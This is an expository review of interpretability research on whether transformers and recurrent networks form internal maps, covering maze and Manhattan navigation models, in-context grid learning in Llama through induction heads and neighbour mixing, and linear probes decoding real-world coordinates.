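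The researchers tried to add a passage by switching on its feature at every semicolon, and to remove one by setting its feature to zero. They used 200 examples per connection and checked whether the model's path fitted the altered maze. Adding passages worked more often than removing them. The researchers suggest that the models rely more on signs that a passage exists than on the absence of such signs.

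Stan's results only weakly support that explanation. Adding a passage worked in 35% of cases and removing one never did, but the removal tests used mazes with more connections than Stan had seen in training, which it could not solve anyway. The asymmetry could also arise because setting a feature to zero at the semicolon leaves the two cell tokens before it unchanged, so later layers could recover the connection from them.

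These interventions are good evidence that the features affect the route. But they concern which cells connect, and a network can represent connections without any axis for north–south or east–west.

### A Manhattan navigator with both codes

A much larger street map makes it easier to separate position from available moves. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) analysed a 48-layer transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through Manhattan. The model predicted the next move in a ride from the origin, the destination and the moves so far. Vafa and colleagues had concluded from the model's illegal moves that it was far from recovering the street map.

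Beckmann and colleagues took the average hidden state at each intersection and subtracted the overall average. On new rides, comparing hidden states with these averages identified the current intersection 99.7% of the time at layer 18. A linear probe trained on 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with R² = 0.988. In an untrained copy of the model, the comparison identified the intersection 53.4% of the time and the probe's R² was 0.474.

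The high scores in the untrained copy probably come from the inputs. Rides that pass through neighbouring intersections tend to share origins, destinations and recent moves, so even random weights would give those intersections similar average states. Training clearly added a lot. But the researchers caution that they have not shown the network uses this geographic layout, and smoothly varying states could also produce a good score on held-out intersections.

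They did show that the network uses the vectors for individual intersections. In the test, the taxi was at intersection X, one move from its destination. At layer 11, they subtracted the vector for X and added the vector for T, another intersection one move from the destination but in a different direction.

| Edit | Chose the correct move from T |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Vectors for random intersections | 8% |
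| Vector for T | 93% |

The success rate for T is strong evidence of an absolute code, because the edit changed only the encoded location of the taxi and the model nearly always acted as if the taxi were at the new location.

The same model also had a relative code, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. To find it, they subtracted each intersection's average state and grouped what remained by the direction of the destination. The subtraction kept differences between locations from being mistaken for a direction signal. In new rides, they could read the direction to the destination from the resulting plane with a median error of 18°.

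Removing that plane barely affected whether moves were legal, but it cut the model's success rate from 94% to 23% for destinations 18 to 32 moves away. Removing a random plane of the same size left the rate at 94%. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it with a median error of 18°. The code is relative but not egocentric, because its directions are fixed to the map.

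Legal moves still strongly influenced the hidden states. The researchers sorted the intersection vectors into 104 clusters, which matched groups based on legal moves (0.574) better than groups based on location (0.192), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. A plot of the intersections could therefore mostly reflect legal moves, although the edits show that the model also encodes individual locations.

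The Manhattan results also support Baumgartner and colleagues' claim that the training data affect which code develops. In the model trained on random walks, 99.6% of intersections could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 17.1% in a model of the same size trained on noisy shortest paths. Yet both models had a working compass, with steering errors of 18° and 23°, so a network can learn a usable relative code without a precise absolute one.

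The walk-trained Manhattan model, like the smaller one, stored the result of past moves instead of recalculating it. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing position information from past tokens cut the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing information about past moves cut it only to 99.0%.

Finding both the agent's and the goal's positions in hidden states does not by itself reveal a relative code, as the corridor network showed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes reconstructed grid worlds from a language model's activity, recovering 72% to 100% of agent cells and 83% to 99% of goal cells. Accuracy in pinpointing either one fell steadily as the grids grew, so the map was coarse. Recovery can be high even with a coarse map, because a probe can recover most agent cells by also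 marking their neighbours.

### Rings in recurrent networks

In some recurrent networks trained to navigate, the hidden states form rings instead of grids. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* describes an agent with 128 hidden units that learned to solve random 10×10 mazes while seeing only the 3×3 squares around it. After each success it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could improve its route. In many cases, the principal components of the hidden state formed a ring, and direction changed smoothly around it.

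The researchers caution that such rings are "two-dimensional abstractions" and do not confirm that the whole hidden state matches spatial features. Their sampling is another reason for caution, because a hidden state that repeats traces a closed curve whatever it encodes. To avoid recording poor routes, they either chose states from stable loops, in which the agent repeated the same route, or fed the agent the same sequence of observations repeatedly.

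They then converted each path into a 21×21 image and found rings in the principal components of the images too. They compared the two datasets using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each dataset, that correlate as strongly as possible. The first ten pairs correlated above 0.8, compared with about 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks.

A stricter baseline used hidden states that were partly constrained to produce the right actions and otherwise random. Its first few correlations were also strong, but the later ones dropped quickly. The first few pairs in the trained agent may therefore reflect little more than the actions it took. The later pairs are better evidence of a richer code, although a detailed record of the route could produce them without separate codes for direction and distance.

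The researchers also copied activity from successful routes into the agent. Copying it along the dimensions most correlated with the path images cut the typical time to settle on a good route from about 250 steps to about 50, and randomising the other dimensions did not remove the benefit. The correlated dimensions therefore matter, but the copied activity could just as easily contain a sequence of actions as a map. Randomising the correlated dimensions returned the time to about 250 steps, the same as in a normal run, which does not fit well with the paper's description of a collapse in performance.

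A ring is even less surprising when the training target is circular. Neuroscientists trained recurrent networks with 248 units to compute position on a circular track from velocity and remember which of two contexts they were in. The networks had to output the sine and cosine of position, which a linear readout can produce only if the hidden states form a ring in at least one plane.

The plot showed two rings, one for each context, and its three components explained about half of the variance. The rings were more closely aligned than chance would predict. This alignment is more informative than the rings themselves because the task did not require it. The position readout uses only two of the 248 dimensions, so the rings could have had different orientations in the rest.

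The researchers also found 988 hidden states that would stay almost unchanged without any input, and about 60% of these lay on the rings. This is better evidence that the rings store position than the plot is, because a network that stores its position must be able to hold its state still when nothing moves.

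## Random walks on a grid read by a language model

After a language model reads one long random walk on a grid, a plot of its hidden states can take the shape of that grid, even without any training on grids. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported this for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. "In-context" means that the model learns from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. They concluded that the model rearranges its representations of words to match the grid, and that this allows it to predict the walk. But a mechanism that copies from earlier in the text could produce both the predictions and the plot, so later studies have tested whether the model uses the grid-shaped representations to predict the walk.

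### A map of sixteen unrelated words

Park and colleagues randomly placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4×4 grid. They gave the model the list of words that a random walk on the grid visited. Unlike the walks that Baumgartner and colleagues used, these contained no compass words, so the text does not distinguish rows from columns or the grid from its mirror image. A model can infer which words are neighbours, but not which direction is north.

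The researchers took hidden states from layer 26 of 32 and averaged them for each word over the latest 50 tokens, about three occurrences per word. They then projected the 16 averages onto two principal components. As the walk grew to about 1,400 tokens, the plot came to look like the grid. They found similar maps for rings and hexagonal lattices, and in other Llama and Gemma models.

The map sometimes appeared outside the first two components. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring was in the second and third. In another test, the researchers arranged the seven days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The first two components still showed the ordinary week, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model predicted the scrambled order well, so a standard two-component plot would not have shown the structure that mattered for the task.

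### Dirichlet energy and the argument for reorganisation

Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy to measure how closely the hidden states follow the graph:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the class mean of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. It would be zero if every word had the same hidden state, so the researchers repeated the analysis with standardised hidden states, which cannot all be the same. The results were similar but noisier.

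Their argument that the map enables the task has four steps:

1. The energy falls as the text gets longer, so neighbouring words become more alike.
2. If the class means minimise the energy without collapsing together, their first two principal components are the slowest non-constant waves on the graph. These are the waves that make smooth data look like a map. The researchers proved this step mathematically.
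3. The energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy begins to rise quickly. They infer that the model learns the structure first and then uses it.
4. Simple memorisation does not fit the accuracy curve. On a grid of 25 words, a model that was always right about words it had seen before would score 87% after 50 tokens, by their formula. Llama instead improved slowly at first and then quickly.

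The second step is true regardless of what makes the energy low, so it does not show that the model is searching for the graph's structure. The fourth step rules out copying that is perfect after a word has appeared once or twice, but not copying that becomes more reliable as examples accumulate.

### How an induction circuit predicts the walk

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 conference, proposes copying of this kind. An induction circuit is a pair of attention-head types that together complete repeated patterns. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces one on the sequence "a b c a b":

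1. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the current hidden state. The hidden state at "c" now records that "b" came before it.
2. At the second "b", an induction head in a later layer looks for tokens that came after an earlier "b". It finds "c".
3. The induction head copies "c" into the current hidden state, which makes "c" more likely as the next token.

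The second stage depends on the first. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight previous-token heads from the language model Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on artificial repeated sequences from 4.05% to zero, whereas removing random heads gave 4.40%. The direction of the effect is clear, but the starting accuracy was very low.

In a random walk on a grid of words, any word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a valid step. If several words have followed "apple", a circuit that copies in this way can spread the probability among them. A 1,400-token walk contains each of the 48 possible steps on a 4×4 grid an average of about 29 times. A model could therefore do the whole task from a record of word pairs, without representing the grid.

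### Removing the two kinds of heads

Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of the top previous-token heads and induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero during the grid task. To find these heads, he gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens, and ranked all 1,024 heads on two scores. The previous-token score measured how much a head attended to the preceding token, and the induction score measured how much it attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

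| Heads removed | Probability the model gave to valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would score 0.19. Removing random heads from outside both top-32 lists had little effect, which shows that the large drops were not just from the general damage of removing heads. Accuracy fell when the top induction heads were removed but still rose as the walk went on, whereas it stopped improving without the top previous-token heads.

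The grid still appeared in the plots after the 32 induction heads were removed, even though accuracy fell by more than half. This is good evidence that a map is not enough for accurate prediction. The grid disappeared when the 32 previous-token heads were removed, but this does not show whether the map is necessary, because the removal also damaged the copying circuit.

This account also fits the timing that Park and colleagues observed. The map depends only on the first stage of the circuit, so it could appear before the second stage predicts well.

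In the conference abstract, Arditi describes task performance as "fully explained" by induction circuits. The ablations support a slightly weaker claim, because accuracy without the top 32 induction heads was still twice that of uniform guessing. Lower-ranked copying heads or a different mechanism could account for the remaining above-chance accuracy.

### One round of neighbour mixing

Previous-token heads could produce the map because they add information about the preceding word to each hidden state. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid. The hidden state for "apple", averaged over many occurrences, therefore contains information about "apple" and each word next to it. The averages for two adjacent words each contain information about the other word, and those for words two steps apart contain information about a neighbour they share.

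Arditi used a simple model to show that mixing each word's vector with those of its neighbours is enough to produce a grid. He gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers. The principal components of these vectors showed no grid. He then added to each vector the average of its neighbours' original vectors. After this one step, the first two principal components showed a clear 4×4 grid.

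The size of the effect is easiest to calculate on a ring. Take eight words with perpendicular vectors e₁ to e₈ of length one, and mix each with its two neighbours:

vᵢ = eᵢ + ½(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ₊₁)

The principal components are again waves around the ring. Mixing multiplies a wave with k cycles by 1 + cos(2πk/8), because the average of any point's two neighbours is cos(2πk/8) times the value at that point. The wave's variance is therefore proportional to (1 + cos(2πk/8))². Centring the data removes the constant wave, k = 0.

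| Cycles around the ring | Number of components | Share of variance before mixing | Share after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 29% | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 14% | 0% |

Before mixing, all seven components are tied, so the plot is arbitrary. After mixing, the two slowest waves hold 73% and place the words on a perfect circle. The Dirichlet energy halves because the squared distance between neighbours falls from 2 to 1, while the distances between all other words increase. We therefore cannot use falling energy to tell a model that has inferred the graph from one that mixes each word with the word before it.

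In the same calculation for Arditi's 4×4 grid, with exactly perpendicular vectors, the first two components account for 37% of the variance, up from 13% before mixing. A linear fit recovers the row and column from these two components with R² = 0.97. The map is about a quarter wider through the middle than along its edges. Park and colleagues noticed a similar distortion in Llama's map and attributed it to the walk visiting central words more often. The simple model weights every word equally and still produces the distortion, because words at the edge have fewer neighbours to average.

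Individual hidden states in Llama also show signs of mixing the current word with the previous one. Arditi projected the last 200 hidden states onto the plane of the class means and labeled each with its current and previous words. The hidden state for "math" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math" when the previous word was "plane", and between those for "egg" and "math" when it was "egg". At least in that plane, then, the hidden states don't depend only on the walker's current location.

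### Why the grid appears late

Arditi acknowledges that the simple model leaves a lot out. It adds the previous word's vector unchanged, whereas a real attention head passes it through a matrix that keeps only a limited number of dimensions and may transform them heavily. The simple model also mixes in the previous word's vector only once, while Llama has many heads and layers.

Timing is a bigger problem for the explanation based on previous-token heads. These heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 tokens, so more averaging cannot explain the delay. Something in the hidden states must change as the text gets longer.

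Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a possible explanation. They assume that attention at each layer combines four kinds of connections: from a word to its own occurrences, to occurrences of its neighbours, to all words, and to the first token. In tests on real models, these accounted for more than 70% of attention connections. Two processes then produce the map:

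- As the text grows, the hidden states for each word settle towards a vector that depends only on the word and no longer on its place in the text. The remaining difference shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tokens.
- From layer to layer, attention repeatedly averages each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Waves that change quickly across the graph shrink relative to the slow ones.

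"Low frequency" in the title refers to these slow waves, which repeated mixing quickly favours. On the ring, if each layer mixed the vectors in the same way, the two slowest waves would hold 73% of the variance after one round, 89% after two and 96% after three.

The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. The fast waves fade, but the slow ones remain and can grow. Yang and colleagues found that the total energy in Llama decreased across layers while the energy in the slowest waves increased.

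However, they assume an attention pattern that already connects each word to its neighbours, so the theory explains how a map follows from local attention but not how the model finds the neighbours. Their neighbour connections are also a generalised form of induction head, and Arditi's map persisted without the 32 strongest induction heads. If the theory is right, other heads must do much of the neighbour averaging.

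Yang and colleagues predicted that the model would tolerate noise, which adds fast waves. They replaced 1% of steps with jumps to random words, and the model eventually predicted almost no invalid steps. Copying could produce the same result, because after a long text each valid step has occurred far more often than any particular random jump.

### Moving and removing the map

Park and colleagues also tested directly whether the map affects the model's predictions. They changed the first few principal components of the current word's hidden state to match those of another word, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

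| Change to the hidden state | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| First two components moved | 61% | 57% |
| First three components moved | 77% | 68% |

This shows that these components have some effect on the output. The researchers call the test preliminary and conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions. The result doesn't show that the model uses the components as coordinates. Under neighbour mixing, they still contain part of each word's identity, so moving them could make the model treat the current word as a different word and look up what had followed that word.

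Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, used ten walks with the same words in the same places to find three dimensions that captured most of the model's map of the grid, then deleted them from the hidden states. The probability the model gave to valid next words fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. When three random dimensions were deleted instead, it was 89.7%.

Removing the top 32 "copy heads", apparently the same as Arditi's previous-token heads, lowered the score to 28%. Removing the map's dimensions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads contribute to the task.

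The drop to 69.5% is good evidence that the deleted dimensions matter, but deleting random dimensions is a weak control because they contain little of the difference between words. A fairer test would delete directions that vary as much between words but show no map of the grid.

Ransome also compared the planes in which the maps appeared. They were similar when both the words and the layout stayed the same, but nearly unrelated when the same words changed places. Neighbour mixing would produce this difference, because the directions depend on which words are adjacent. A model with general-purpose row and column axes would probably reuse them, so the result counts against a fixed coordinate system for every grid.

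### Maps that do not help with other tasks

A model with a usable map should be able to answer other questions about the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families.

In the first experiment, the models predicted the next word of a walk reliably when the walk was at the start of their own response and they only had to continue it. They performed poorly when the walk was in the user's message, because several formatting tokens then came between the last word and the answer. The hidden states fitted the grid about equally well in both cases.

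The result shows that a clear map is not sufficient for good predictions. It also fits the copying account. An induction head attends to what came after earlier occurrences of the current token, and a formatting token does not occur in the walk, so the head has nothing useful to copy.

In the second experiment, the models read a walk and then pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and had to apply the rule to another word. They could not find the answer by copying a single step from the walk, because no walk moves two steps at once. On the 4×4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time.

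That is better than guessing among all 16 words, but ruling out words already used could explain most of the accuracy. Only eight pairs on a 4×4 grid are two steps apart vertically in the right order. Lepori and colleagues showed the model six of them, which use up 12 words, and the question uses one more. Guessing among the remaining three words would be right 33% of the time.

Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when given explicit coordinates. Lepori and colleagues use the term "inert" for representations that a model forms but cannot use for the task.

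*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested models after showing them up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with a walk, a two-step rule and answers. Every demonstration assigned the words to different places, so the models could not reuse its answers. Accuracy improved on all five kinds of graph, and even demonstrations from differently shaped graphs helped.

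The map was no clearer with demonstrations than without. A probe that predicted which words were neighbours worked equally well in both cases, and the Dirichlet energy barely changed. But with more demonstrations, the probe detected the information in largely different directions, and removing those directions hurt predictions more, relative to removing random ones.

These results rule out the claim that models can never use such representations. They do not establish that the models use a map, because random directions are again the only comparison, as Matsutani and colleagues point out. Time is also a possible confound. Their walks had only 48 to 80 steps, so neighbouring words tended to occur at similar times, and a signal for time alone could help the probe identify neighbours. Testing the probe on words matched for their average time in the walk would show whether it does.

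### Predicting steps that never occurred

Correct predictions of steps absent from the text would be stronger evidence against copying. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of this test with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*.

The first used 36 words on a 6×6 grid and walks of up to 1,024 tokens. The test sequences were five words long and contained no four-word run that had appeared before. After a long walk, the model gave higher scores to neighbours than to other words. Including the test sequence once near the start made almost no difference, which the researchers take as a sign that the model does not rely only on copying.

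This rules out copying of whole sequences but not of word pairs. A 6×6 grid has 120 possible steps, so a walk of 1,024 tokens contains each one 8.5 times on average. The walk would therefore contain nearly all the word pairs that a pair-copying circuit needs, and one more example of each would make little difference.

In the second, more informative version, each cell of a hidden 4×4 grid had four words, and every visit to the cell produced one of them at random. The researchers withheld the steps between certain pairs of words in neighbouring cells, but the model still favoured the correct words when tested on those steps.

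Copying exact word pairs cannot explain this result. But the four words in each cell were related, such as four animals or four foods. If the walk often went from an animal to a food, a circuit that matched words by meaning could predict a new animal-food pair without a map of the other cells. Using unrelated words in each cell would remove this shortcut.

Hosseini and colleagues also found that the path through the hidden states became straighter as the walk went on. Across five lengths of text, straightness correlated at 0.99 with the scores for neighbours. Both rise with length, so the correlation is weak evidence that one depends on the other. The researchers did not test this by intervening on the hidden states.

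### Two graphs in one text

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) placed the same 16 words on both a grid and a ring, then gave Llama-3.1-8B a sequence that alternated between 100-token sections of walks on each. When both graphs were equally common, they found both in the principal components, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that local copying would instead produce a single blend.

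Orthogonality is not evidence here, because principal components are always orthogonal. Neighbour mixing can also produce two separate maps. For example, suppose the same 17 words lie on two rings, one linking each word to the next and the other linking it to the word four places ahead. The words start with perpendicular vectors, and each then has an average of its neighbours' vectors added, with 60% of the weight on the first ring and 40% on the second. The first two components then show the first ring as a perfect circle and account for 29% of the variance, while the next two show the second ring as a perfect circle and account for 23%.

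One of the paper's measurements is also evidence against a closer match to the graph. In the ring condition, the normalised Dirichlet energy rose slightly as the text grew, from 0.785 to 0.828, but by the paper's definition a closer match would lower it.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that the model needed more text to learn the grid than the ring. They interpret this as a bias against complex structures, measuring complexity by the number of links (24 for the grid and 16 for the ring). But a copying circuit could show the same difference, because the grid has more steps that must appear in the text before the circuit can copy them.

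They then copied the final word's hidden state from a text about one graph into a text about the other that ended with the same word. A score of 0 means the model's preference for one graph's neighbours over the other's did not change, and 1 means it switched completely.

| Layer of the copied state | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 |
| 26 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.99 |

The near-complete switch at layer 30 is unsurprising because the model has almost finished computing its prediction by then, so transplanting the whole state largely transplants the answer. The intervention also raised the scores of neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the receiving text. The model therefore could not have copied these pairs from that text, but the transplanted state came from another text in which they could have appeared.

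Steering gives cleaner evidence. The steering vector was the average difference between hidden states in grid and ring texts. Adding five times this vector to hidden states in new ring texts moved the preference 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2% towards the grid, and a vector from texts with shuffled graph labels moved it 1% away from the grid.

These controls rule out general disruption and show that the model's predictions respond to a shared difference between grid and ring texts. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about structure work in parallel. But the vector had much less effect on neighbours that the text had not shown. If the words kept their places across texts, the vector could also have worked partly by favouring words in the centre of the grid, which a random walk visits twice as often as the corners. Either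 way, a vector that distinguishes a grid from a ring does not specify where the walker is on the grid.

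## Locations of real places decoded from language models

The hidden states that a language model produces for place names can be used to predict where many of those places are. In the best-known demonstration, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) decoded latitude and longitude from the general-purpose Llama-2 models and concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model". Latitude and longitude are fixed to the Earth, so a map in these coordinates would be an absolute code. Researchers have since asked how much of the result could come from word associations, since texts about neighbouring places tend to use similar words.

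### Linear probes on Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from a database built from Wikipedia, leaving out places whose articles had few readers. They gave each model the names, took the hidden state at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. They did the same for places in the United States and in New York City. The table shows R² on held-out places for probes trained 60% of the way through each model's layers.

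| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A non-linear probe improved the largest model's world score only slightly, to 0.926. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the place name lowered the score.

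Gurnee and Tegmark also described how the probe could succeed even if the model had no map. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no other geographic information. A probe could weight each direction by that country's average latitude, and would then predict that latitude for every city in the country. The model would represent only which country each city is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its training labels.

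To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the proximity error, the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to that place's true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data, but not at the right distance.

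The researchers call this weak evidence that the model has learned geographic features. They acknowledge that the model could also have features for regions that cross national borders. If Portugal shares features with Spain and Brazil, for example, a probe trained without Portugal could still place it roughly between them. The result was much worse within New York City, where leaving a borough out of training raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from random.

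The philosophical paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues for a stronger conclusion from these maps, that the model's representations "go beyond mere statistical associations". To assess that claim, we need to know what statistical associations alone can do.

### Static embeddings as a baseline

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this with static word embeddings, which are fixed vectors computed for each word from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. "Paris" has the same vector whether the sentence is about France or Texas. Barenholtz represented each place by averaging the vectors of the words in its name, so no network processed the name as a whole.

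Three widely used sets of static embeddings reached R² values of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 with the same places, train-test split and kind of probe. Word associations alone therefore account for at least half of the variance in the coordinates.

Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish places that share a name. To remove this disadvantage, Barenholtz also used entity vectors, each of which represents a Wikipedia article instead of a word. Each was trained to predict which other articles are connected to its article and which words appear around links to it. These vectors are also static, but someone has already identified the place each one represents. The table covers the held-out places that have an entity vector.

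| Representation | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match the language model Pythia-2.8B in R², but Pythia's median error is only half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places decoded to the wrong continent can outweigh many small improvements. The locations decoded from Pythia must be more precise for the typical place but include some larger errors, so the match in R² doesn't mean that the two representations encode location equally well.

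The comparison also gives the entity vectors an advantage, because a language model has to identify each place from its name. The entity vectors come from Wikipedia, as do the place names. Barenholtz presents these vectors as proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance, not as a fair comparison. Averaging word vectors, however, ignores word order and context, so it probably understates what word associations could achieve.

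Llama-2's advantage over both baselines must come largely from the layers that process the name. Vector length explains little of it, because cutting the hidden states from 4,096 dimensions to 300 principal components, the same length as the static vectors, lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02. The model's input embeddings don't explain it either. Averaged over the tokens of each name, they gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static vectors.

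### What country averages can explain

A predictor can reach a high R² for world coordinates by knowing little more than each place's country. Barenholtz showed this with an oracle that was given the true country, which a language model would have to infer, and predicted the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.911 for Llama-2-70B. An R² of 0.9 is therefore not enough to show that a model encodes where places are within their countries.

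Barenholtz isolated position within countries by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlating the remainders. The oracle would score zero on this measure.

| Representation | Within-country correlation, latitude | Within-country correlation, longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 |
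| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Barenholtz concludes that every representation orders places poorly within countries, and that most of the language models' advantage comes from identifying the right country. This describes the probes fairly but understates what the hidden states contain. A probe that minimises its total error gains little from using local information when 96% of the variance is between countries.

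Another of Barenholtz's tests shows how much local information the earlier probe missed. Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2's hidden states that a place's country could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on what remained. Its predictions had within-country correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so they can account for at most about 30% of the variance within countries. Also removing the part that static vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's hidden states contain a fair amount of information about position within countries, and much of it is missing from the static vectors.

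Removing country information also cut R² for the raw coordinates to 0.01 or less. R² would fall close to zero even if the network stored exact coordinates, so this result is not strong evidence that the model represents only countries. Subtracting each country's average from exact coordinates would leave only the displacement from the country's centre. That displacement makes up 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% in longitude, so R² could be at most 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude.

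### Leaving out a continent

Most of the countries that Gurnee and Tegmark left out had neighbours in the training data, so the probe could interpolate. Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out a whole continent. The table shows the median errors in degrees for Llama-2-7B.

| Left out of training | Latitude error | Longitude error |
|---|---|---|
| Random places | 3° | 8° |
| Africa | 20° | 17° |
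| Americas | 27° | 153° |
| Asia | 7° | 70° |
| Europe | 34° | 24° |
| Oceania | 54° | 148° |

Across all five continents, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so the probe did worse than always guessing the average of the held-out places. The static vectors and Pythia also had negative scores. The negative scores count against Llama-2 having one straight axis for latitude and another for longitude that a probe can find from any part of the world. If it had such axes, a probe trained on the other continents should also work in the Americas.

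The failure does not rule out every kind of map, because a linear probe could not extrapolate from place cells either. A place far from the training data would activate cells that had been inactive throughout training, so the probe would have no useful weights for them. A linear probe could fail in the same way on a code made of many local patches.

Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that Llama-2 represents each place as a mixture of nearby reference points, with coarse points for large regions and finer ones for smaller areas. This idea fits the failure on unseen continents better than a pair of straight axes does, though neither study tested it directly.

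### Why text contains geography

Nearby places often share a language, a climate, a currency and institutions, and writers often mention them together. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from the way their names occurred together in news articles. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of the fictional Middle-earth.

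Words that aren't geographic terms can also help predict a place's location. Barenholtz looked for ordinary words whose GloVe vectors were most similar to those of place names in one part of the world. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western places were closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places were closer to the tropical disease "dengue". Similarity to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. These words are the most extreme of nearly 16,000, so they illustrate the effect but don't show its typical strength.

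Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that such statistics can produce a map. Their argument has four steps:

1. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their individual probabilities. Define the association Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ). It is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they do so three times as often.
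2. Word-embedding algorithms approximately learn vectors whose dot products reproduce M.
3. Assume that the association between two place names depends only on the distance between the places. The researchers call this translation symmetry.
4. If the places are evenly spaced, the space has no edges and the vectors have enough dimensions, the principal components of the vectors are sine and cosine waves across the space. The variance of each wave is the strength of that frequency in the curve relating association to distance.

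The last step is again the Toeplitz result for smooth data. The theorem also gives a reason for the smoothness, because it derives the similarity of the vectors from the statistics of text. If association falls exponentially with distance, slow waves have the most variance, even when the space has edges.

The theorem also explains why a linear probe can predict latitude well from such vectors even though they have no latitude axis. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a coordinate, and each faster wave improves the approximation. The researchers proved that the squared error of a probe using the first r components has an upper limit that eventually shrinks as r^(−1/D), where D is the number of spatial dimensions. On a two-dimensional map, using four times as many components then halves that limit.

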